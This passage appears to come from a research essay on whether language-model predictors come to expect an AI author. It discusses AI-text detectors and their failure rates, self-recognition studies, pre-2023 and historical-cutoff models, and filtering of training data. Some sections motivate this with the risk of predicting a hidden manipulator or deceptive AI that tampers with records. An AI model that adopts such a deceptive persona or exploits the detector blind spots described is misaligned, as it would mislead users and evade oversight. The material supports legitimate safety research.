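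Scientists also ask AI for ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists on a free ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring new directions, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate, but when they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves. More than two-thirds used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). The scientists had chosen to join an AI programme, and the study doesn't show how many of the ideas ended up in papers.

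The strongest evidence that AI now produces results comes from the number of papers rather than their wording. Contaldi found that from 2022 to late 2025, while many scientists were using chatbots, the number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew at its usual rate of about 8% a year. Growth rose sharply in early 2026, a few months after companies released models that can work on long tasks with little supervision.

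The change was largest in mathematics, where researchers posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026, excluding those also listed under computer science. At the earlier growth rate of 7.3% a year, they would have posted about 4,230 in September 2026, so nearly half of that month's papers were in excess of the earlier trend. Single-author papers rose by 70% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 33% for papers with several authors. In particle physics, growth in theoretical papers increased from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if AI can do much of the work that doesn't require experiments.

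Contaldi's counts are still indirect evidence. They don't show which papers AI helped to produce or whether those papers are any good, and some other change in theoretical fields could have had the same effect. AI clearly did help to produce his own paper. An AI agent retrieved the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 messages from him. In the 2024 data, mathematics had the lowest share of AI-modified abstracts of any field that Liang and colleagues studied, so the vocabulary of a field's papers may be a poor guide to where AI will do the most research.

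### What a strong paper now suggests about its author

In 2022, a predictor could attribute almost any good research paper to people working without AI, because there was hardly any other kind of author. For a paper from 2026, fluent prose is much weaker evidence that people wrote it without AI. Before ChatGPT, papers from countries where English is not the main language used far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared.

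Exceptional quality is also becoming weaker evidence of human authorship, at least for peer reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. A hurried reviewer who gives an AI a simple prompt may get worse results. But a predictor with information about AI reviews like King and Worthington's should treat an outstanding review from late 2026 as a sign of AI, much as it would an outstanding game of chess.

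As with web pages, the risk depends on whether AI chose a paper's argument or only edited the prose. If AI supplied the main argument in 5% of the 2026 astronomy papers that show signs of AI, it would be the real author of about 4% of all recent astronomy papers. With the likelihood ratio of 4.6 from the earlier example, a demand for high quality would then raise the probability of an AI author to 17%. If AI instead supplied the argument in 30% of those papers, which is consistent with the same word counts, the probability would be 62%.

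## Whether language models can tell AI-written text from human-written text

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 attributed its essay to "an AI writer" when the byline came at the end, but to "Sophia" when the byline came first. The model may have detected features of AI writing in its own text.

The late byline and the model's training as an assistant are other possible explanations. The name "Sophia" is ambiguous because it is also the name of a famous humanoid robot. The researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test later.

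One essay is weak evidence. But if the model did react to its own prose, it may start out predicting a human author and stop doing so as it adds its own text to the prompt.

### Why recognising text may be easier than writing it

A model treats its own words as evidence about who is writing, but this doesn't have to raise or lower its estimate on average. Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 1% chance that the author is an AI, and it imitates both humans and AIs perfectly. About one continuation in a hundred will look like an AI's work, and the estimate will rise towards 100% in that case. It will fall towards zero in the others, so the average stays at 1%.

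The average rises only if the model can detect flaws in its own imitation of a human. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely, because checking something is often easier than producing it. For example, a computer can easily check whether two primes multiply to a given 617-digit number, but finding those primes is far harder. Similarly, a model may detect an invented reference more easily than it can write a paper without one. They concede that the reverse may hold for some kinds of problem, and a model that is better at writing than at detecting flaws would avoid this effect.

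Suppose that when a model tries to write as a human, an AI author would be 10% more likely than a human to write each sentence it produces. If the model initially puts the probability of an AI author at 1%, its estimate reaches 10% after 25 sentences, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100. If an AI would be only 1% more likely to write each sentence, the estimate is still below 3% after 100 sentences. This example overstates how fast the estimate rises because it treats every sentence as independent evidence, whereas the tenth appearance of a favourite phrase is weaker evidence than the first.

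AI-written text in a prompt can cause the same problem. A user might ask a second AI to write a realistic news report to put in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predictor could identify the report as AI-written and continue it as that AI would. They also describe a case in which the predictor treats the text as its own output. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction, so accurate prediction no longer requires the text to match the outside world.

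All this requires the signs of AI authorship to affect the model's predictions. A detector may find signs that have no effect on what the model writes next, and a model that answers wrongly when asked about authorship may still use the signs in its predictions. Most of the research concerns detectors and direct questions, so it is only indirect evidence about predictions.

### How detectors work

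Researchers have used several kinds of detector to measure AI text on the web, and developers can use them to clean training data. Binoculars, one of the detectors in the web studies, makes its judgement from the predictions of two existing language models, without any training on examples of AI text. It first computes one model's average loss on the words of the text. The loss is low if the words are predictable, as they tend to be in AI writing. (Perplexity, the more usual measure, is the exponential of this average.)

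A low loss alone is a poor test, because the subject matters as well. A machine-written story about a submarine captain who keeps bees contains many unlikely words, since whoever wrote the prompt wanted something unlikely. Binoculars therefore also computes how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text, and divides:

score = average loss on the actual words / average loss of one model on the other's predictions.

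Suppose the bee story has a loss of 3.2 and a human news report has a loss of 2.7. The cross-entropy between the two models' predictions is 4.0 on the story and 2.5 on the report. Dividing loss by cross-entropy gives scores of 0.80 for the story and 1.08 for the report. The lower score correctly identifies the story as machine-written, whereas loss alone would make it look more human than the report.

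The method needs a fair amount of text. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts with 256 tokens and 20% of those with 128. Reducing its false alarms from 5% to 1% raised its misses on another collection of texts from 20% to 27%. It also flags human text that language models have memorised, which made a website hosting the Bible look machine-written.

Pangram and similar detectors are trained classifiers. Their makers collect human texts along with AI-generated or AI-edited ones, and train a model to output the right label. Open Pangram, for example, started as a small Llama language model. A classifier can pick up any regularity that separates its examples, including ones nobody has thought of, but it may fail on text unlike those examples. Visokay and colleagues tested both kinds of detector, along with the commercial Pangram 4, on collections of AI text:

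| Share of AI texts caught | Binoculars | Open Pangram | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, fully AI-generated | 73% | 72% | about 87% |
| English, person and AI writing together | 34% | 94% | – |
| Other languages | 15% | 36% | 71% |

The top right figure follows from the overlap between the two Pangram detectors' misses. The texts in other languages came from 2023 models, so they don't show how well the detectors work on text from current models.

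Classifiers are particularly weak at detecting text from new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test with scientific abstracts written by GPT 5.4 shortly after its release. Pangram 3.2 judged 66% of them fully human, although it made no mistakes on the human abstracts. A version released in May 2026 did much better, presumably because its makers had added examples from the new model. Pangram's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) had put its accuracy at 99%.

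Editing can lead to both missed AI use and false alarms. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), AI leaves a regular pattern of style in text it writes, but not in human text it edits. Edited text does use some words more often, such as "notably", which was 27 times as frequent as in human text. False alarms become more common when users count a detector's "mixed" label as AI use. On college application essays from before ChatGPT, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms with the "AI" label alone. For the detector GPTZero, the rate was about ten times higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts.

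### Asking a model who wrote a text

Language models have only recently become good at recognizing AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one text at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The models had no tools and no examples to compare. On a sample of 860 documents, where guessing would give about 50%, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose was 55% for GPT-4o from 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

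On a much larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Pangram 4.1, the latest version of the commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. Many of these documents were public before the models' training ended, but accuracy on newer stories was at most 3.4% lower, so the models had probably not just memorised the answers.

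The leading models did worse when an AI had rewritten or polished a person's text, recognising the AI's part in 77% to 81% of cases. Some of the edits were tiny, though, with the AI changing only about 2% of the words in the lightest version of one collection.

For the risk from predicted authors, whether a model can tell where the ideas came from matters more than whether it can tell who wrote the prose. Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas correctly 97% of the time. When people had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, it recognised the AI's contribution in 98% of cases, compared with 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models tended to treat precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. If predictors do the same, a prompt full of such detail might make them more likely to predict a human author, at least until AI research papers become equally precise.

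The same models can sometimes identify the particular person who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, working from the text of one review at a time. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. This is strong evidence for the argument's basic premise, that a model trained on enough text can work out who is writing.

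A model's answer to a direct question about who wrote a text is still different from the estimate a good predictor would use, which depends heavily on the text's date. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, three of the leading models changed at most four verdicts each, no more than when the researchers reran the test. The documents' style may have been so clear that the date added nothing, or a model asked to judge authorship may look at style and neglect the prior odds.

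### Asking a model whether it wrote a text itself

Researchers have also tested whether models recognise their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that several models could pick out their own summaries of articles more often than chance. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models became very good at this after further training, and the better they recognised their own text, the more strongly they preferred it.

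Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied why one small model seemed able to recognize its own writing. Part of its apparent success came from length, because the model usually wrote more than the people did. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from a human's but mostly not from another AI's.

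They then showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. The chat version scored between 52% and 66% on four collections of text, where chance was 50%. The base version scored between 48.5% and 50.3%, no better than chance. Both versions could have used their own predictions of the words in each text. The chat version would usually have scored higher by saying yes to the texts whose words it gave the highest probability, so its predictions contained useful information that its answers mostly didn't reflect.

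In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, however, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found no such ability. They had ten models write security questions, then tested whether each could pick out its own answer. The models tended to choose the answer they judged best, regardless of which model had written it.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models on 1,000 texts of 100 words and 1,000 texts of 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they only had to say whether a text was their own, their average accuracy was 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

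These failures are less reassuring than they seem, because a predictor can drift towards an AI author without knowing that the AI is itself. Bai and colleagues tested the models only on AI-written texts, so their test couldn't show whether the models recognise AI writing in general. Desai and colleagues found a large gap between recognising AI writing and identifying which model wrote it. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A model's training data can contain plenty of text by its predecessors, but they can hardly include its own writing, because none has been published yet.

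Bai and colleagues also found that, with the longer texts, 97.7% of all guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, some models treated GPT and Claude as the most advanced models and associated good writing with them, which may explain this pattern. This resembles the chess inference in using quality as a clue to the author, though here the models were choosing only among AIs.

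### What a model's predictions use

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether authorship affects a model's predictions. They had Llama-3.1-70B read answers that it and four other assistants had written to the same 20 prompts, and measured how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. The assistant version was clearly more certain when the text was its own. Each of the other four models was also more certain on its own text, so Llama's answers weren't simply easier to predict.

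The base version of Llama showed no such difference. The researchers also tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. Its base model did not show the effect either. The effect appeared after training on example conversations, but at first only for text in the assistant's part of a chat. After later stages, it also appeared for text outside the chat format. Across models, the effect was larger in larger models and roughly zero in those with about 2 billion parameters.

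This recognition may be shallow. A model's own answers consist mostly of words it expected, and G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When they strengthened this signal, the model's predictions became less certain. The model could therefore be reacting to a run of unsurprising words, much as Binoculars does, without representing an author at all. Even if it becomes more certain about the next word, it doesn't necessarily expect an AI to be writing.

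*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Tran, 2026) provides further evidence that such signals affect predictions. It found that 13 of 25 open models internally represented their own messages differently from other messages, and that their next-token predictions followed this difference.

A model's reports about its own text seem to depend on a separate mechanism. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked whether somebody had supplied the opening, and the model could often tell. Its verdict depended on comparing the answer with a plan it had stored while processing the question. When the researchers replaced the stored plan with one from a question about haggis, the model no longer noticed that they had supplied the opening. None of the information that changed its verdict was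 in the signal for surprise. So a model might deny having written a text while still processing it as familiar when making predictions, and asking it is an unreliable way to find out which author it is predicting.

### Whether base models expect an AI author

The argument about predicted authors applies most directly to base models, but the evidence on whether they can recognise AI text is weaker and mostly negative. There is still good reason to expect them to recognise it, because recognising an AI style helps a model predict the words that follow. About a quarter of web pages contain AI text, so training on recent data constantly rewards this ability. Training hardly affects a belief in a hidden manipulator, by contrast.

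*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested whether base models trained after ChatGPT's release present themselves as chatbots, as some researchers had expected. It used the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", which chatbots often complete by denying that they have experiences. The base version of OLMo gave that ending almost no probability, even though its four trillion tokens of training data included the phrase. Training on example conversations then made that ending about 200 times as likely. The base model could play a chatbot that denied having experiences if a story called for one, but it didn't do so by default.

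The result shows that AI text in the data doesn't automatically make a base model speak as an AI. It is weaker evidence about unsigned essays and papers, where an AI author would have no reason to mention that it is an AI.

Base models also leave fewer recognisable traces in their own writing than assistants do. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models continue the first sentences of 256 human texts. GPTZero gave the continuations by the base version of Llama-3-8B an average probability of 97% of being human, and Pangram gave them 99%. For the assistant version, the figures were 30% and 17%. These detectors therefore seem to recognise mainly the style that models acquire when developers turn them into assistants.

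If a base model can't recognise its own text as AI-written either, its estimate of the author should stay close to the one it formed from the prompt. But detectors are trained mostly on examples from assistants, so they may miss flaws that the base model would detect. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with each opening sentence written by AI, the continuations looked slightly less human. A shift in that direction is expected from the feedback argument, though one sentence of AI text had only a small effect.

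The way a user draws tokens from the model also matters. Hubinger and colleagues generated their GPT-3.5 essay at a temperature of zero, so the program always took the most probable token. People don't write like that, which makes such text unusually easy to recognise as machine-written. G. and Lindsey found a related effect in the base version of Llama. The model's uncertainty stayed about level as the text grew longer when they drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but it fell steadily at lower temperatures. The essay may therefore overstate how fast a model drifts towards predicting an AI author in ordinary use.

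These base models are all weaker than the predictors the argument is about, and the Llama models' training data end in 2023, when AI text was still rare on the web. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at recognising AI text closely tracks a model's general ability. A base model of late 2026, trained on far more AI writing, could behave quite differently.

### The experiments proposed in 2023

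Hubinger and colleagues ended their paper with a list of experiments, several of which concern when models predict AI authors.

| Proposed experiment | Closest results |
|---|---|
| Test how well models tell AI text from human text, including their own | Done for many assistants by Desai and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues; Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a small base model |
| Show the model expert and amateur work, and see which it attributes to an AI | Partly done: Bai and colleagues found that models link good writing with GPT and Claude, but used no human texts |
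| Measure how step-by-step reasoning changes the probability of "this was written by an AI" | Partly done: Desai and colleagues found that asking for explanations made GPT-6.1 Sol better at judging whose ideas a text contains, but they measured accuracy |
| Tell the model that someone has built very advanced technology, and see whether it credits humans or AIs | Not covered by these studies |
| Ask the model to predict what another language model, the model itself or a future superintelligence would say | Not covered by these studies |

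They also suggested labelling AI text in the training data, so that the label a model predicted would show whether it was predicting a human or an AI author.

The best test of the worry would combine several of these ideas, using a strong base model trained on recent data. Researchers could give it human-written openings of papers that range from mediocre to outstanding, let it continue each one at normal temperature, and measure the probability of an AI byline after every paragraph. They would also need to take the same measurements in papers written entirely by people. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a rise in the probability came from the model's own prose or from a tendency to assign late bylines to AIs regardless of who wrote the text. The result from the GPT-3.5 essay is still uncertain for this reason.

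## Keeping AI-written text out of the training data

A predictor learns from its training data how often AI systems write text like its prompt. Developers choose that data, so they could try to leave out everything an AI wrote. They can use only text written before AI writing became common, or filter newer text.

Such a model's training data would include plenty of text about AI, enough to learn that powerful systems exist, but none of those systems' output. Hubinger and colleagues hope the model would learn that the process that collects its data doesn't record AI writing. It might then predict a human author even for an extraordinary paper. This filter would remove text written by AI but keep other text about AI, whereas the filter in Tice and colleagues' experiment removed text about AI, whoever wrote it.

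### Text from before ChatGPT

A Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 cannot contain text from 2024, so a snapshot's date is a better guarantee of a text's age than the publication date on the page. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a pool of text from every snapshot between 2013 and 2022, which is 340 terabytes compressed. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put its size at 240 trillion tokens. Because the pool runs to the end of 2022, it may include text that ChatGPT wrote in its first few weeks.

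*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a smaller collection of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit discussions, self-published fiction and news. Where possible, the collection includes only text from December 2022 or earlier. It was built for phrase searches, but it would also be large enough to train a small model.

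Common Crawl's archives can shrink, since it honours deletion requests and periodically removes material. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building datasets now that are large and rich enough to train good models well into the future.

Some text from before ChatGPT is machine-written. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) cites work from 2022 that found machine-generated spam in web data. Websites also published automatic translations long before ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Visokay and colleagues estimate that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 contained AI text, depending on how well linked the site was. This seems too high for a year when hardly anyone had access to a language model, and is probably partly leftover detector error. The commercial detector they used as a check flagged only about 0.01% of old pages.

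The difference changes a predictor's prior that an author is an AI. With the likelihood ratio of 4.6 from the invented example about quality, an AI share of 4.9% gives a 19% probability of an AI author, while a share of 0.01% gives about 0.05%.

Bad machine text in the training data does little harm, because a model that has seen only spam and clumsy translations from machines will take excellent writing as a sign of a human author. Articles that name an AI as their author may be more of a problem, even if they are rare. The GPT-3.5 model that credited its essay to "an AI writer" came out before ChatGPT, and Hubinger and colleagues thought the model had already seen enough articles by AIs to recognise one.

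### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen year. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans calls these models "vintage" and describes 2019 as an easier cut-off than 1900 or 200 AD. Economists want them for testing forecasts, because predicting a market crash isn't a fair test for a model trained on text about the crash. Historians want models that write and reason like people of a given period.

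Models with recent cut-offs are mostly small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on models of pre-1918 Polish, lists TiMaGPT, twelve models with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The largest models with a historical cut-off are TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) and talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, mostly from books in Harvard's library, and talkie on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840.

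Luo and colleagues compared the base versions of several models on two standard tests. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 32% |
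| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

The best historical model is about as good as GPT-2 XL, which has an eighth as many parameters. Historical models score lower than modern ones partly because the tests assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, using the same design and amount of computing as talkie. It did better than talkie on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

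Poor transcription probably explains part of the rest. All of talkie's text comes from scans of printed pages, and the usual software misreads many of them. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on such transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. A model whose training data stopped in 2021 wouldn't have this problem, because web text is already digital.

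These projects also show how hard it is to keep later text out. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". An early version of talkie produced facts about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the final version still produces some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The leaks come from wrong dates in library records, and from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer AI transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert invented modern facts into the old text, so a collection of books from before 1931 can contain AI writing.

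Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the training text, then measured how probable the resulting models rated short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models with historical cut-offs gave lower probabilities to events after their cut-off, while the probabilities from the modern Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly level across the whole period. This is good evidence that the cut-offs mostly worked, though average results can't rule out a few leaks.

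AI text can also enter after pre-training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had one Claude model rate its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this made talkie less true to its period, and an earlier version was answering in lists after the process. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, limiting every answer in their training examples to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The simplest way to predict human authors is to use the base model, without this later training.

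These models show that a date cut-off is practical and that the result can imitate its period better than a modern model, though nobody built them to test whether they predict human authors. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, although the newest reasoning models dominated the benchmark overall.

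*Chronologic* also reports that no model's writing was entirely free of a style that language models share. If that includes models trained on very little AI text, the style must come partly from how models generate text and how developers tune them. Removing AI text from the training data would then not stop a model from sounding like an AI. But a model that had never seen AI text could not have learned to associate this style with AI authors, so it should be less likely to drift towards predicting an AI author as it reads its own output.

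### Predicting the past

Hubinger and colleagues propose training a predictor only on past data, then asking for documents dated no later than the present. This lowers the prior odds of an AI author and also changes the probabilities the predictor assigns to other facts about the world. A model trained on data up to 2026 may assign a meaningful probability to some laboratory having already built a dangerous AI, which it would have much less reason to do if its data ended in 2015.

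An earlier cut-off therefore makes it safe to request text with a lower natural probability. If it reduces the probability *m* of a hidden manipulator from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, a request with a natural probability of one in a thousand carries a risk of about 1% instead of 50%.

An earlier starting point may also make the research less likely. Far fewer people worked on AI alignment in 2015. If a full solution is a hundred times less likely to follow from the world of that year, its natural probability is one in 100,000, and the risk is back at 50%. Going further back helps only while it reduces the chance of a hidden AI by a larger factor than the chance of the research.

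The years after the cut-off create a further risk. A predictor trained on text up to 2019 and asked for a paper from 2026 has to forecast seven years of AI progress that the user already knows about. It may predict that AI writes a lot by then, even though its training data contains hardly any AI text. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a stranger possibility, that the predictor takes its own existence as evidence. Every history it predicts might then have to include people building a predictor like it.

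Another option is to train on all available text and ask about an altered past, which avoids the loss of data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war in 2020. Training text up to 2022 shows that no such war happened. The model might still predict text from a world where the war did happen, as the user intends, but it might also infer that the prompt is fiction or that a deceptive AI has tampered with the record. This approach is safer only if the user understands which of these the model will infer.

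### What a date cut-off costs

The most obvious drawback is outdated knowledge. A model whose training data ends in November 2022 has no information about the AI systems that alignment researchers now study. A user can put recent papers in the prompt, but these can't replace four years of science. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites studies in which language models did worse on text from after their training period. Larger models had the same problem, and further training on newer text only partly fixed it.

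Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research showing that a model's stated cut-off often doesn't match its actual knowledge. Someone relying on a date cut-off for safety would need to check the data instead of trusting the stated date.

The stock of old text is also finite, though large. A strict filter reduces the 240 trillion tokens from before 2023 to about 3.8 trillion. According to Mohri and colleagues, that is too little for a model with a trillion parameters, even with repetition, which brings diminishing returns after about four passes. A looser filter leaves 24 trillion tokens of the old web, including many near-duplicates, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). By comparison, the programmer Simon Willison reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens, though these included images,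 audio and video as well as text.

Mohri and colleagues offer some hope of getting more out of old text. They trained models of different sizes on a random sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw sample after enough passes through it. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

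They estimate that training on the whole unfiltered pool could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 100,000 times what Inkling took, which was about 10²⁵ by the usual approximation. For now, a developer whose training data stops at 2022 has enough text for a capable model but gives up everything people have written since, and falls further behind every year.

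### Filtering newer text

A filter would let developers keep newer human writing. Its success depends on how much AI text it misses. If AI wrote a share *p* of the original text, then

AI share after filtering = *p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

Suppose *p* is 24%, the estimated share of web pages with AI text, and the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 pages, AI wrote 2,400 and people wrote 7,600. The filter misses 240 of the AI pages and keeps 7,524 of the human ones, so about 3% of what remains is AI-written. The table shows the results for different sensitivities. The last column shows the result of applying the likelihood ratio of 4.6 to the remaining AI share.

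| Sensitivity | AI share after filtering | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24% | 59% |
| 72% | 8.2% | 29% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 13% |
| 97% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI texts in one English collection, and the best commercial detector found 97% in another. Reducing the share of AI text in the training data to 0.01%, the level in the old snapshots, requires a sensitivity of about 99.97%, or missing only about three AI texts in 10,000.

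Developers can raise a detector's sensitivity by flagging more text, which also produces more false alarms. The false alarms would ruin a measurement, but they are acceptable in a filter if there is plenty of human text to spare. With a specificity of only 80%, the developer loses a fifth of the human pages, and the sensitivity needed to reach 0.01% hardly changes. The main difficulty is finding any threshold at which a detector catches nearly all the AI-written text.

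Filtering also leaves less AI text when the pages come from domains that had less to begin with. About 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, and a filter with 97% sensitivity reduces that to 1.3% of the pages that remain. For .gov pages, the same filter reduces the share from 5.8% to 0.2%. A developer could combine old snapshots with filtered newer text from the sites that use AI least.

This approach nearly fails for recent science. Saad and Ting estimated that AI wrote or edited part of 87% of astronomy papers from the first half of 2026. If a developer tried to filter out all of these, again with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99%, the filter would remove about 85% of the papers, and 17% of those left would still be AI-assisted. The developer could keep papers that AI only polished, but would then have to distinguish polishing from writing, which is much harder.

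The calculations also assume that a detector misses every kind of AI text equally often, but detectors are worst at recognising text from new models. Suppose new models wrote a quarter of all AI text, and the filter misses 66% of their text, as one detector did with abstracts by the newly released GPT 5.4, but only 3% of text from older models. After filtering, 5.6% of the data would be AI-written, and new models would have written 88% of that. The filter would remove most text by weaker models but leave most text by the stronger ones, which are the AIs most likely to have written an outstanding paper.

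### Published filtering experiments

Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for an AI detector. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including decoy pages that trap a crawler in a maze of generated nonsense. It searched two monthly crawls in FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page from such a maze. A simple statistical program had strung words together into phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter scored the page 0.985 for English. The filters kept only about 3% of the maze pages in the archive, but fluent AI text should pass far more often than nonsense does.

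Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a filter based on a real detector. They used two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and Wikipedia articles in chunks of 512 tokens. Each model read the first half of each chunk and wrote its own second half. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these continuations, had the copy write new ones, and repeated this for nine rounds.

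When the training text was entirely AI-written, the models got steadily worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, and how much worse depended on how they drew tokens. When the models drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59, while SmolLM2's rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. When SmolLM2 always chose the most probable token, its perplexity reached 90.

In the next experiment, the researchers mixed human and AI text without labeling which was which for the training program. Their detector was right 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text but only 86% of the time on new subjects and text from GPT-4, a model not included in the detector's training. Because of these errors, they sampled training examples at random, favoring texts the detector rated as likely human-written, instead of deleting the texts it flagged.

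This prevented the decline. After nine rounds, perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower than without the detector. With equal amounts of human and AI text, the method beat a perfect filter that removed all the AI text. Some of that gain may come from a larger training set, since the method drew 1.5 times as many examples as the pool contained.

Beating a perfect filter in this way doesn't solve the authorship problem, because the best result came from keeping some AI text, and the detector scores AI text higher the more human it looks. Drayson and colleagues also chose detectors with fewer than 200 million parameters, because a filter for training data has to use little compute. The predictor trained on the filtered data may be thousands of times larger, so it could well recognise AI text that the filter missed.

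### Model collapse and the authorship problem

The decline in these experiments is called model collapse. A finite sample of a model's writing misses some of the rarest words and ideas, so the next model doesn't learn them. Models also make errors that no human writer would, and later models copy them. The losses and errors build up over the generations. In one series with SmolLM2, a score for variety fell from 83 to 24, compared with 89 for human text.

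Most research on filtering AI text tries to prevent this loss of quality. The risk of predicting an AI author is different because it grows as AI writing gets better. A model trained on a mixture of human text and excellent AI text could avoid collapse and still attribute every outstanding paper to an AI.

Drayson and colleagues cite evidence that models avoid collapse if developers keep adding enough human text, or keep all the older text as AI text accumulates, but neither remedy removes the AI authors from the data. Selecting the best AI text can even increase their share. In the invented example, if a developer keeps only texts with a score above 1, the AI share rises from 24% to 38%. The filter makes no difference to a prompt that requires a score above 3, because it keeps all such texts, but a vaguer prompt would lead the model to predict an AI author more often.

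The experiments of Mohri and colleagues suggest that as models grow, one of the two problems may even ease while the other worsens. The researchers think large models cope with junk because they can tell it apart from ordinary text. The same ability would let a large model learn from AI text without copying its faults in every context. It would also help the model learn how AI authors write and when to expect one.

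### Developers add AI text on purpose

Many developers add AI-written text to their training data instead of filtering it out, because good human text is scarce and a language model can turn a messy web page into a clear explanation.

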